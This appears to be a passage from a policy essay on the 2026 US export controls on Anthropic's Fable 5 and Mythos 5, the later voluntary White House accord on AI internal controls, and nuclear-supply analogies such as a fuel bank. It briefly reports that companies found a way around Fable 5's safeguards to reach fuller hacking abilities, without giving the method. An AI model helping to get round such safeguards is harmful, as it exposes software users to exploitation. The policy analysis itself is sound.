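The Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger justified the export controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version. Anthropic replied that the technique had only led the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that several weaker models had found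 the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is correct, the order took an American product away from users around the world while leaving the same ability available from a Chinese competitor.

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to supply a limited group of trusted partners, including over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had promised the government earlier access to new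 models, prompt reports of misuse, and computing power for official testing.

A supporter of an AI agency could find much to like in this episode. A government identified a possible danger, took only hours to stop a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and obtained stronger safeguards in less than three weeks. But that government acted alone, on evidence it did not publish, and no foreign user or government could appeal. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to follow a transparent process set out in law. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the official reviews as ad hoc, and reported that, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers.

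Allies were alarmed. Al Carns, a British MP who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, complained that a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers, companies and hospitals were trying it out. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) includes his complaint and many like it. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners."

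The United States provoked a similar reaction as a nuclear supplier in 1974, when it stopped signing new contracts to enrich uranium for foreign reactors because it was running out of capacity. Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed the next year to supply reactors and enrichment technology. A supplier that abruptly restricts supply, even for a defensible reason, encourages its customers to look for another supplier, which may set weaker conditions.

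### The White House accord of 29 September

Three months later the same government asked the leading companies for much less. On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, a team to check that the controls worked, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure the company fixed any problems.

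The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law, and that Amodei said how to deal with AI's risks was "still under discussion". But earlier that day Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology (Associated Press, 2026).

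The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said they would set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also aim to have their board committees review compliance by that date, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. If the companies publish the auditors' findings, other governments could learn something about how well the controls work, but those governments have no way to require publication.

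Nvidia, which signed the accord, supplies chips to most of the other signatories, so it could help enforce the agreement by refusing to sell to a developer that failed an audit. The accord does not require this, and Nvidia would be turning away its best customers. The developers could also lose money by complying. According to Bove, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its May funding round and was preparing to list its shares. A long pause would put some of that value at risk.

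The US government also has a lot to lose from binding limits on frontier AI. Rugaber and colleagues noted that spending on data centres had sped up American growth and lifted the stock market, which had encouraged wealthier Americans to spend more. Binding limits would put those gains at risk shortly after the government had taken credit for them. In the 1970s the nuclear suppliers gave up sales of a few sensitive plants and kept the much larger business of selling reactors and fuel, but an AI agreement that limited frontier models would restrict the products that the largest companies are counting on for growth.

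The US government could cut off foreigners' access to a company's most advanced model in an afternoon, but it left the same company's safety controls to a voluntary promise, even though it had the power to enforce those too. It acted in June because it saw a threat to national security, but in September it saw mandatory controls mainly as a burden on American companies. If an AI agreement relied on American enforcement, other governments would have to expect that enforcement to follow the same priorities.

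### A peaceful benefit for countries without frontier companies

Article IV of the NPT promised non-weapon states help with nuclear energy, and many of them think the supplier countries broke that promise. Iran and other developing countries have long complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts equipment that the treaty entitles them to. The suppliers answer that the treaty protects only peaceful uses and that they must guard against military ones. An AI agreement that combined export controls with promises of access would cause the same dispute.

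An AI agreement would also have to compete with free open-weight models. A country that can download a model four months behind the frontier will not accept inspections and trade rules in return for slightly better software. It may value reliable access more. Suppose a frontier model is worth 100 a year to a country, an open-weight model is worth 85, and suddenly losing access to the frontier model would cost the country 60. The country should choose the open-weight model if it thinks the chance of losing access in any year is above one in four. After June 2026, some governments might well put the chance that high.

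European researchers disagreed about how to reduce that risk. Konrad Rieck, of the Technical University of Berlin, wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thought Europe could not match American models and should instead secure access to them through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats, The Decoder reported. Jonas Geiping, of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, pointed out that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity to run them. Kenya or Bangladesh would find either course far harder, since their markets are too small to make trade threats credible.

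Nuclear suppliers eventually addressed a similar worry. In 2019 the IAEA took delivery of uranium for a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which holds about enough to load one large power reactor. A country can buy from the bank if its usual supplier cuts it off for reasons that are not technical or commercial. Access depends on the IAEA's findings rather than the supplier's politics, because the country must have a safeguards agreement in force and no unresolved questions about its compliance before the agency's Board.

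An AI agency could hold computing power in several countries and keep capable models there under contract, so that hospitals and public services could keep using them during a dispute between governments. It would need fair rules for refusing access, and suppliers would still need to be able to stop a model that proved dangerous. The agency could require a supplier that restricts access to give its reasons, let the affected governments challenge them, and apply the same restriction to users in its own country.

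Besides software, the poorest countries would need electricity, chips, trained staff and models that work well in their languages. They also have a claim to safety information, since they share the risks. Accascina points out that no shared system exists for reporting incidents across borders. Such reports would be a small burden for the leading companies.

Guaranteed access would be a larger concession for Washington, because it would have to give up some of its freedom to switch models off for other countries. It might agree if it would otherwise lose those customers to Chinese open-weight models.
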